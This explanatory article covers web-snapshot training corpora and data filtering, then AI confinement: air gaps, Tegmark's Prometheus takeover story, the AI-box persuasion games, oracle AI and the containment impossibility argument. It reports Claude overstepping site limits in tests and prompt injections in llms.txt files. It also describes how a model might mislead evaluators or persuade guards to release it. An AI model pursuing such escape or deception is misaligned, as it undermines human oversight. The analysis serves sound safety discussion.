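# Training an AI on a stored copy of the web, and disconnecting the training cluster for security

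## What a stored copy of the web is, and what disconnection means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people put on the web. Before training starts, someone downloads billions of pages and saves them as files, so the model does not browse the web for this text. The saved pages, as they stood on particular dates, are called a snapshot. The developer then selects and cleans the text to produce the corpus, and copies it to storage beside the training cluster, the thousands of linked processors that train the model on it.

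Since the corpus sits on local disks, a developer could in principle disconnect the cluster from outside networks and still train the model. The reasons to do so are that thieves might steal the finished model over the network, and that the model might do things on the network that nobody wanted. How much disconnection would achieve depends on the stage of training, because the model needs no connection in the first and longest stage but may well have one later. It also depends on what "disconnected" means, since people use the word for quite different arrangements.

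### Tokens, prediction and weights

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, because common words are usually one token and rare words break into several.

The model is trained to predict the next token. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training software looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39; with a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

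Training adjusts numbers called weights, which together make up the model and are stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

This first stage is called pretraining. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Baack (2024) calls the resulting model a "massive token prediction machine". It continues whatever text it gets and does not reliably follow instructions. Later stages turn it into something people can use.

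### Common Crawl

The largest public source of snapshots is Common Crawl, an American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, where he began to worry that a company with so much web data would monopolize innovation. According to its *About* page, Common Crawl has about 18 staff as of 2026, gets most of its money from the Elbaz family's foundation, and holds more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data that anyone can download for free.

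For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were academic researchers. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which drew more than 80% of its training tokens from filtered Common Crawl data. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. The openly documented corpus of Olmo 3, a newer model, also includes Common Crawl data. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and the leading companies publish little about what they train on. Outsiders can therefore inspect Common Crawl but not these companies' private corpora, which may differ from it.

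Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). The full content is 360 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), and the compressed plain text is 5.84 tebibytes. The text fits on one large hard drive, so a courier can carry a month's worth to a cluster that has no internet connection.

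The crawler cannot fetch everything, so it needs a rule for choosing. Since 2017 the rule has been harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain lies to all the others in the network of links:

H(*v*) = Σ 1/d(*v*, *u*), summed over all other domains *u*,

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. A domain with direct links from three others, and with four more at two steps' distance, scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Google's PageRank, the better-known measure, gives more weight to links from domains that themselves rank high. Spammers can inflate such a score by building farms of pages that link to each other, and Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page gives this as the reason for preferring harmonic centrality, which is harder to game.

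In *Mixture of questions* (Hugo and Nagel, 2023), a mailing-list exchange, the project's crawl engineer explains that a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. The crawler finds addresses by following links on publicly visible pages and by reading sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish. It does not reach anything behind a login. Its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each month the crawler picks two or three billion of them, favoring new addresses and those it has not visited in a while.

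### Why the copy is not "the whole web"

Common Crawl has encouraged the misunderstanding a little. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the organisation's purpose as providing "a copy of the Internet", but further down calls the dataset a sample that does not generally include any entire website. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* quotes Common Crawl's crawl engineer as saying that the claim of completeness is "absolutely not true" and that the archive's share of all existing addresses is "very, very small".

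Nobody can say what percentage of the web a stored copy contains, because servers assemble many pages on request, from the visitor's location, the time of day or the terms of a search, and so the web has no fixed number of pages to divide by. Thompson's *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* explains this at more length. The percentage can be estimated for a bounded piece of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) measured the overlap between each pair of 15 crawls of German university sites, made with a different crawler between 2013 and 2021. If every crawl captures a share *c* of the reachable pages, and a share *α* of pages survives each year, then two crawls *t* years apart should overlap by *c* × *α^t*, and extending the fitted curve back to a gap of zero gives *c*. The fit gave *c* =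 0.46 and *α* = 0.73, which means that a crawl captured a little under half of the pages it could have reached and that 27% of addresses turned over every year. The method assumes that a crawler samples roughly at random, which real crawlers do not do, so the 46% is a rough figure even for German universities.

The gaps in Common Crawl also follow patterns. Well-linked sites return month after month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimate that about 40% of domains form a persistent core, while the rest appear intermittently. Most of the text is English, in part because the crawler runs from the United States, so multilingual sites serve it their English version. Images and PDFs are rare.

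Site owners also block Common Crawl's crawler, which takes only two lines in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that Common Crawl obeys. Facebook has blocked it for years, and *The New York Times* does so now. This skews the crawl towards sites that don't opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that, in a sample of Slovak sites, 2.94% of those in Common Crawl's lists opt out, against 4.78% of those that are not. Blocking affects only future crawls. In late 2025, a public dispute arose over whether Common Crawl had been honest with publishers who want old captures deleted. The organisation calls the accusation that it lied to them "untrue", according to PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

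This matters because the crawler does not favour good text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared a 2024 crawl's coverage of each of 5.65 million hosts with the host's score from a text-quality classifier, and found a correlation of −0.08. It estimated that the crawl missed about 58 million high-quality pages. "High-quality" here means a high score from the classifier, though other classifiers gave similar results. Developers cannot make up for the missing pages by filtering afterwards, because filtering only removes bad pages from those the crawler fetched.

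Common Crawl removes little apart from spam. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it, and its director told Baack that classifying content is up to the user. The developer therefore does nearly all the selection that shapes a model's knowledge when turning the snapshot into a training corpus.

### When a model needs the internet

During pretraining, the software feeds the model a passage, scores its predictions, changes the weights and moves on to the next passage. The model cannot take actions such as requesting another page, opening a connection or running a program, so connecting the cluster to the live internet would add nothing to what it learns.

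In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. For the first ChatGPT, the attempts were chat replies ranked by people, which needs no internet either. Newer models practise longer tasks, such as repairing a program or researching a question, using tools. The model writes a command or search query, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text. If the tool is a browser on the live web, the model can fill in a form on a stranger's website.

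Testing before release uses the same tools and carries the same risk. Developers can replace the live web with saved pages or mock websites, though this makes the tests less realistic, and they have begun to do so. Southern (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude submitted real forms. A company may therefore truthfully say that its model learned from an offline copy of the web, even if the same model later spent months training online.

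### Air gap, logical isolation, sandbox

An air gap physically separates a computer from all outside networks. No cable or radio link connects them, and staff remove or disable the computer's wireless hardware. Data goes in or out only on a drive that somebody carries. Militaries keep classified networks this way, and some nuclear plants do the same with their control computers.

With logical isolation, the machines stay on a physical network and software controls what traffic can pass. For example, a company that rents processors in a commercial data centre can set the firewall to block every connection between those processors and the internet. This is far cheaper than an air gap and, when it works, stops the same traffic. But because the physical connection remains, an administrator can reverse the setting in minutes, and so can an intruder with the administrator's password.

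Unlike the other two arrangements, which isolate machines, a sandbox isolates a program. When a model practises repairing software, the developer typically has it work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and limited permissions, so that a destructive command damages only a disposable copy. The developer decides separately whether the sandbox can reach the internet. Many sandboxes can, because programmers' tools often download components, so a report that a model ran "in a sandbox" does not establish whether it was offline.

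### What still crosses the boundary

Even behind a true air gap, a training cluster needs data and software from outside, and people need access to it. The corpus is many terabytes of data from a web where anyone can publish. An isolated machine cannot update itself, so staff must download each software update elsewhere, check it and carry it across. If they fall behind, the machine keeps flaws that attackers already know about. Engineers need access to run the training, and technicians need it to replace failed parts.

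A disconnected training cluster still has to send some data out. Researchers need its logs and test scores during training, and to earn money from the model, the developer must copy the finished weights to online computers that answer customers' questions. Hardware that lets data flow in only one direction works well for loading the corpus, because nothing can leave through it, but the weights, logs and scores need another route out.

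Even a well-sealed cluster takes in a good deal of text that earlier models wrote if it trains on a 2026 snapshot of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate corrects for the known error rates of AI detectors.

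### Four threats

Disconnection bears very unevenly on the things that people fear.

- Theft of the weights. Whoever copies the file has the model, without the cost of training it. Cutting the network closes the route for a thief who works from a distance. It does less against an employee with a drive, and nothing for the copies on the computers that serve customers.
- The model acting on outside systems. This can happen only where the model acts at all, in reinforcement learning, in tests and in use. Isolation prevents it for as long as the isolation holds. After release the question returns, because many customers want a model that works online.
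- Harmful material coming in with the data. It may be knowledge that a developer would rather the model lacked, or text that somebody planted in order to change how the model behaves. Disconnection hardly touches this threat, since the developer carries the material in. An analysis listed on Common Crawl's *Blog* covered 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI systems to read, all from the July 2026 crawl. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack an AI that reads them.
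- Influence through the model's outputs. People read what a model writes and act on it, with or without a network. A model could mislead the researchers who evaluate it, or leave a flaw in a program that it writes for them. That program starts running on connected machines as soon as an engineer copies it out.

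## Prometheus, a fictional AI in a disconnected room

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens his book *Life 3.0* with a story about an AI that learns from a stored copy of the web on machines with no internet connection. The magazine *Nautilus* reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds a system called Prometheus and makes it especially good at programming other AI systems so that it can improve itself. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning. By two that afternoon, it is on its fifth version and far beyond their benchmarks. Within a few years, the team runs the world.

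The cluster is in a locked, air-conditioned room and is disconnected "for security reasons". Its disks hold Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter, much of Facebook and a selection from YouTube. A public crawl could not have collected all of this, because much of Facebook requires a login, and Tegmark does not explain how the Omegas got it.

Unlike a model in pretraining, Prometheus can also act while it learns, so the disconnection has to contain its actions. It rewrites its own code, watches films to learn how to make them, and on its first day writes programs that do paid work for the Omegas.

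### The room and Pandora's Box

The Omegas worry about theft, and their chief executive warns them that governments would steal the code if they knew of it. But they say they are confining Prometheus because they can't predict what goals it will have after redesigning itself many times. They want it to be unable to get out even if it tries.

The Omegas keep the main system behind an air gap. Its only output is the messages and documents that Prometheus sends to one computer they control.

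The programs Prometheus writes need a different barrier, because the Omegas want to earn money by running them online. Their first source of income is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes programs that do the tasks, and the Omegas run them on computers rented in Amazon's cloud. Since the Omegas can't fully understand the programs, they can't rule out that one would spread copies of itself.

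The Omegas run each program in a virtual machine they designed, nicknamed Pandora's Box. It simulates a computer with no keyboard, screen, loudspeaker or network. For a transcription job, one audio file can go in and one text document can come out. After each job, the Omegas erase the memory and reinstall the program, so it carries nothing over to the next.

The box is less secure than Tegmark suggests when he compares its rules to the speed of light, which nobody can exceed however clever they are. It is a virtual machine, a program that people wrote, and security researchers have repeatedly found errors in commercial virtual machines that let software escape. Removing features such as a simulated loudspeaker leaves less code that could contain bugs, which makes an escape less likely but doesn't rule it out. The disconnected room is a stronger barrier because a software error can't send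 data down a cable that doesn't exist, although somebody can still carry a drive across, as happened with the computer worm Stuxnet.

### What people carry out

The Omegas consider computer games as their next product and estimate that they could soon earn $10 billion from them, but a security specialist on the team talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the player's hardware, so it can't run inside Pandora's Box. The same is true of most other commercial software, a market that Tegmark puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The barriers work here, but the Omegas forgo this revenue to keep them in place.

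The Omegas instead look for digital products that are valuable and easy for a person to understand, and they choose animated films, which can't copy themselves onto another computer. Their streaming site earns $10 million a day within a month, and more than $100 million a day after three months.

But films affect the people who watch them. Prometheus has learned from films and their reviews what audiences respond to, and the Omegas later use the same skill for politics. Their online courses include "persuasion sequences", series in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes the viewer want to see the next. Neither barrier prevents this, because the videos leave by the permitted route and influence people when they watch them.

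Prometheus's designs also leave the room. The Omegas refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control. Instead, they hire engineers at several sites and give them research reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. The engineers test the ideas, come to understand them, and build the products. Within two years they are making the best computer hardware in the world, and the Omegas use it to upgrade Prometheus.

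From then on, the confined system runs on machines it helped design. The engineers' testing gives some protection. But the Omegas gave up the games market because they could not fully understand a complicated program, and a radically new processor is hardly easier to understand.

Advice is even harder to check. Prometheus provides the growth plan for the whole business, and later recommends which politicians to expose and whom to bribe. An engineer can test a battery before selling it, but the only way to test a two-year political strategy is to carry it out, and by then the advice has already had its effect.

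In the story as *Nautilus* printed it, Prometheus doesn't escape. It shows no sign of wanting anything that the Omegas don't, and the takeover is their own plan. The barriers protect the Omegas from Prometheus but do nothing to stop the takeover, so an outsider who hears that a powerful AI is safely confined would still want to know who is using it.

### The pull towards reconnection

About a year after the launch, the Omegas open news channels around the world that are often first with a story. The public believes that citizen journalists find the stories, but Prometheus finds them through "real-time monitoring of the Internet".

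Tegmark doesn't say how this fits with a room that has no connection, or whether the Omegas argued about it. He may have forgotten. The Omegas could keep most of the barrier by running a crawler on another computer and passing the pages into the room over hardware that carries data in only one direction.

That works as long as people choose the pages. If Prometheus chooses them, its choices have to leave the room, and a request for a page is a message to whoever runs the server. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in 2002 when he listed "input-only access" to the internet, with the freedom to request any page, among the things a real AI could obviously use to get loose.

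Whether or not Tegmark intended it, the change follows from the business the Omegas have gone into. A film studio can work from a year-old copy of the web, but a news service can't, because the copy contains nothing that happened after it was saved. Most commercial uses fall somewhere in between. The pressure to reconnect therefore comes from how the system is used, and it grows as the system becomes useful for more things, even if training never needs a connection.

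A story is not evidence of what real companies will do, but the Omegas are unusually well placed to resist this pressure. Unlike real developers, who have rivals and customers, they have no close competitor and more money than they can spend. They also turned down a $10 billion market on the word of one specialist. In 2023 Tegmark wrote an article for *TIME* with a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI, which included not teaching it to code and not connecting it to the internet. It was already too late, as the title of a newsletter post about the article indicates, *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, was already searching the live web. OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew some live access in 2026, but only from models in training or being tested.

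### Whether a person can keep the door shut

An AI in a disconnected room can get a connection only through the people outside. Yudkowsky argues that it would succeed, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a person could persuade that person to let it out, even over a text-only terminal. People often told him that they could simply keep saying no, so he offered to play the AI himself against a "gatekeeper" who would try to keep him in.

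Yudkowsky played the first two games in March and July 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Each was to last at least two hours, and he would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper kept him in. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may ever reveal what they said. Yudkowsky requires this secrecy because he expects people who read a transcript to decide that the winning argument would not have worked on them.

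Some people said that nobody could persuade them, and the games provide a counterexample. If a human player can win, a much more capable system should find it easier. But the games are worth very little as a measure of how often confinement would fail, because there were only five, the gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and nobody else can examine what happened. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

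Other people have played since, and the AI's side has also won some of those games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage found Yudkowsky's rules "lacking in a number of ways" and wrote a modified set.

The rules also favour the AI in ways that a developer could avoid. A single gatekeeper decides whether to open the door and may not consult anyone. The AI's player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI's claims. A company could require several people to agree before the system is connected, and could ensure that whoever talks to it is unable to connect it. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but left that to others.

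In one respect the rules are harder on the AI than reality would be, because it wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint from the AI, or gives it limited internet access, has not lost. By that standard the Omegas never lose, although they build what Prometheus designs and eventually let it watch the internet.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more general argument in 2010. He asked whether the "singularity", a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, could be made "leakproof" by developing the AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because the system is useful only if it affects people somehow, and at a minimum they have to observe it. Those observers can also let it out. A system that understood human psychology well enough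 could work out what to say to persuade them to release it, or might persuade them through its behavior alone.

Chalmers concluded that developers would also have to stop information from leaking in, which meant not talking to the system or giving it human texts, from which it could learn how people think.

The Omegas break this rule before they switch Prometheus on. They can do without a connection because they have a local copy of the web, which is probably the fullest record there is of how people argue, buy things and fall for tricks. When any language model is trained behind an air gap, the stored corpus that makes the air gap practical also teaches the model about the people who guard it. A developer can leave some subjects out, but removing all information about people would mean removing almost all human writing.

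Chalmers's argument is weakest where it moves from influencing people to getting out. It assumes that some message would work on each guard, and that the system could find it with little chance to practise. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true. Chalmers accepts that the argument applies mainly to systems far more intelligent than humans. For earlier systems he recommends confinement, as an imperfect measure that is still safer than giving an AI a body and releasing it.

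### An AI that only answers questions

Since a completely sealed system is useless, several writers have looked for a small opening that would be safe. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined one candidate, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They assumed that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines, and that a system well above it could steer the future towards goals that its makers got wrong. Getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, so they asked whether restricting what the system does would be enough. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

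Tegmark's Omegas regard Prometheus as "the perfect oracle", and the story is a fair illustration of the difficulty with oracles. People ask an oracle questions because they intend to act on the answers. If they act on every answer, restricting the AI's own actions matters less and less.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting the AI's output further, to yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries one bit of information. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ messages, or about a million, which is too little for a persuasive speech or a working program of any size. By comparison, a film stored in a four-gigabyte file carries 32 billion bits. The restriction would also remove nearly all of the AI's usefulness, because the Omegas could not have obtained a film or the design of a battery from a few yes-or-no answers.

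Even a one-bit answer can do harm, such as a false "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe. How easily people can check an answer probably matters more than its length. If the AI supplies a mathematical proof in a form that a simple program can verify, its users don't need to trust the AI at all, whereas they have to trust it almost completely for a business plan. The trade-off between usefulness and safety is therefore much milder for some tasks than for others. The Omegas applied a crude version of this idea when they chose "easily understandable" products, but they wrongly assumed that people can foresee a film's effects if they can follow the film.

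Yampolskiy thought that a confined AI should never be let out. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on the 2010 article, Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis, which connects AI confinement to Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973, the computer security problem of how to stop a program from leaking the private data it works on. But Chalmers doubted the conclusion. He argued that someone will probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. This is a difficulty for any policy of isolation, because a developer who confines an AI forever accepts all the drawbacks of doing so and has no control over what a less careful developer does.

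### Whether a program could do the checking

People are slow and open to persuasion, so one might prefer software that inspects each action the AI is about to take and blocks harmful ones. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such software can be perfect. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

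Suppose that someone has written a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*). It takes any program *R* and any input *D*, always finishes, and reports correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. Now take any program *T* with input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
2. When *T* stops, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops. Therefore

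Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

The checker would thus solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting its behaviour would then mean predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

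The best reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It points out that the theorem covers all possible programs, but a developer needs to know about only one. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Likewise, no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

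An example in the 2021 paper now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No general method can identify busy beavers. For programs with five internal states, the best candidate known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and gave a computer-checked proof that the candidate is the busy beaver, though the general problem remains undecidable.

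CSER also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' answer to this was that a system restricted in that way could not help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. That seems too strong, but the restriction would make an AI considerably less useful. Writing and running new programs is a large part of what people now use AI for, and it is the one thing the Omegas designed Prometheus to do well. CSER claims only that the theorem does not rule out predicting the behaviour of such systems, not that doing so is easy in practice.

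The paper's definition of "containable" limits the result further. It requires a control method to block the system whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A gate that blocks everything never lets harm through, but it fails this test because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out only a checker that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one for all possible programs, and it has no bearing on whether an air gap can hold.

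Alfonseca and colleagues seem to have moved some way towards this reading. In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they wrote "total containment" instead and added that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They kept the title, and much of the press coverage followed it.

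A developer can also choose which kind of error to make. A checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program harmless never approves a harmful one. It will also reject many harmless programs, though fewer if it is better at proving things. The Omegas' rule about games took the same approach without proofs. They rejected every complicated program that would have had to run outside the box, because they could not tell which ones were safe.

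## How Olmo 3's training text was selected

In Tegmark's story, the Omegas load whole libraries and social networks onto Prometheus's disks. Before training, real developers discard most of the web text they collect. Their choices matter more when the machines are offline, because the model can't search the web for pages that a filter removed.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, pretrained its Olmo 3 models on a corpus called Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus and the two sizes of model, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute also released the corpus and the software that made it, so Dolma 3 is one of the few corpora that outsiders can follow from the crawl to the finished mix.

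Most of Dolma 3 comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots taken between mid-2013 and December 2024. A page that appears in 50 of them initially counts as 50 documents.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

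### The rules that remove most of the crawl

Crude rule-based filters make most of the cuts. Length rules, which drop very short and very long pages, account for nearly half of what the filters remove. Other rules remove another large share for having too many symbols or too few letters, and a further 12.5% of the original pool for repetitive text. A blocklist of spam and pornography addresses removes less than 1%.

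Other rules delete single lines, such as "items in cart", and then drop the page if little remains. The last rules flag suspicious sentences, such as those with many capitalised words, and drop a page if at least a fifth of its sentences are flagged or if it has fewer than five sentences. A dictionary entry or a table of boiling points could easily fail these tests.

A language classifier also removed every page it rated less than 65% likely to be English. This step removed only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because earlier rules designed for English text had already filtered out most pages in other languages.

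All this filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computers. Training the larger model cost roughly $2.75 million, at two dollars per processor-hour.

### Finding copies

Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Software can find copies easily by computing a hash of each page, a number that depends on the whole text, because identical pages have identical hashes. The institute removed duplicates this way within each crawl and then across all of them, keeping one copy of each document.

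Near-copies are harder. When fifty local newspapers print the same agency story, each under its own header, no two pages are identical. The usual measure of how much two pages overlap is the Jaccard similarity. Software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams, so that "the cat sat on the mat" yields "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". If *A* and *B* are the sets of 5-grams on two pages, then

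J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of 5-grams that both pages contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. Two pages that share 600 5-grams, and have 100 more each that the other lacks, score 600/800 = 0.75.

Nobody can compute this for every pair. With 12.8 billion documents there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and at a billion comparisons per second the job would take 2,600 years. MinHash, a method from the 1990s, finds most of the similar pairs without comparing them all. The clearest published settings are those of FineWeb, an earlier corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, document step by step:

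1. Apply a hash function to every 5-gram on a page, and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, 112 in all, so that 112 numbers stand for the page.
3. Divide the numbers into *b* = 14 groups of *r* = 8.
4. Treat two pages as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.

This works because a hash function in effect puts the 5-grams in random order. Among all the 5-grams on two pages, each is equally likely to come out smallest. The two pages get the same smallest number only if that 5-gram is on both of them, and the probability of this is exactly J. All *r* numbers in a group therefore agree with probability J^r, and a group fails to match with probability 1 − J^r. All *b* groups fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b, so the chance of catching the pair is

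1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

For J = 0.75, a given group matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that all fourteen groups fail to match is about 0.23, so the method catches 77% of such pairs. For J = 0.5, a group matches with probability 0.004, and the method catches only about 5% of pairs. Raising J to the eighth power and trying fourteen times makes the chance of catching a pair rise steeply with J, so the method works somewhat like a cut-off.

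Dolma 3 uses 26 groups of 11 for its web pages, which makes the cut-off steeper and moves it up a little:

| Jaccard similarity | Caught with FineWeb's settings | Caught with Dolma 3's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% |

Both can miss lightly rewritten copies. If someone copies an article and changes every twentieth word, each change alters five 5-grams, so the copy keeps three quarters of the original's 5-grams and J is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. FineWeb's settings would miss about four in five such copies, although any reader would recognise the article at once.

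Dolma 3 probably contains more near-copies than the table suggests. To make the search for them manageable, the institute split the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately. Within each part, the software checked suspected matches more carefully and kept the most recently crawled version. If the institute assigned documents to parts at random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. A story with thousands of copies would still shrink to a few dozen, but if a document had only two copies, both would usually remain.

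The final pass removes repeated passages from documents. If a passage of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words) occurs more than once, as menus and cookie notices often do, the pass keeps only one copy. This removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents.

### Whether removing copies helps

Developers remove copies so that a model doesn't train repeatedly on the same text or memorize it. Hugging Face expected removing copies more thoroughly to produce better models. It went through 96 crawls from newest to oldest, deleting anything that a newer crawl contained. That shrank the corpus to 4 trillion tokens, but a test model trained on it did hardly better than one trained with all the copies left in.

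To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a crawl from 2013 after the procedure had deleted about 90% of it. They trained one model on the surviving text and another on the deleted text, after removing the copies within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text was better, and the surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and turn up in later crawls, so the text found only in the 2013 crawl comes mostly from pages that nobody kept online. Hugging Face chose to remove near-copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

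The Allen Institute knew of this kind of result and still removed copies across all crawls. Ettinger and colleagues accept that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that their method discards it. They preferred to start from a clean set and later repeat pages that a quality classifier scored highly. In effect, they replaced one record of which pages people had valued enough to keep or copy with the classifier's scores, and how well this works depends on how well the classifier judges quality.

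### What the quality classifier rewards

The program is a fastText classifier, a simple, very fast model that adds up evidence from the words and short phrases on a page. It learns to tell good text from ordinary text using examples of each, so the people who pick the examples decide what counts as good.

The good examples for Dolma 3 came from four collections. One contains answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two contain instructions and conversations written by AI models, and the fourth contains a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The ordinary examples were web pages that had passed some basic filters. A high score therefore means a page reads like a helpful answer to a question, from a person or a chatbot. A court judgment or a parish register may score low even if nothing is wrong with it. The classifier may also favour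 AI-written pages, although the crawls end in 2024, when the web had fewer of them than it has now.

The recipe beat the alternatives in controlled tests. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a test bed called DCLM that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes only the text. They started from all Common Crawl data before 2023, some 240 trillion tokens, and ran 416 experiments. In one comparison, they trained models of 1.4 billion weights on text chosen by different filters and scored them on 22 tasks, with 0 meaning guessing and 100 meaning perfect. With no quality filter beyond the basic rules, the score was 27.5. Asking a language model to judge each page raised it to 28.6. A fastText classifier with examples from the Reddit forum and one of the AI-written collections did best, at 30.2.

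Keeping the top fifth of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, worse than using no quality filter. This fits the finding that Common Crawl's coverage of a site, which depends on links, is almost unrelated to the quality of the site's text.

A model with 7 billion weights trained on DCLM's finished corpus scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, scored 66% but was trained with 6.6 times as much computing. Results like these are why almost every developer filters its training text.

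Hugging Face tried a narrower definition of quality. It had Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept every FineWeb page that the classifier scored 3 or higher. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Training small models on it instead of FineWeb raised their scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

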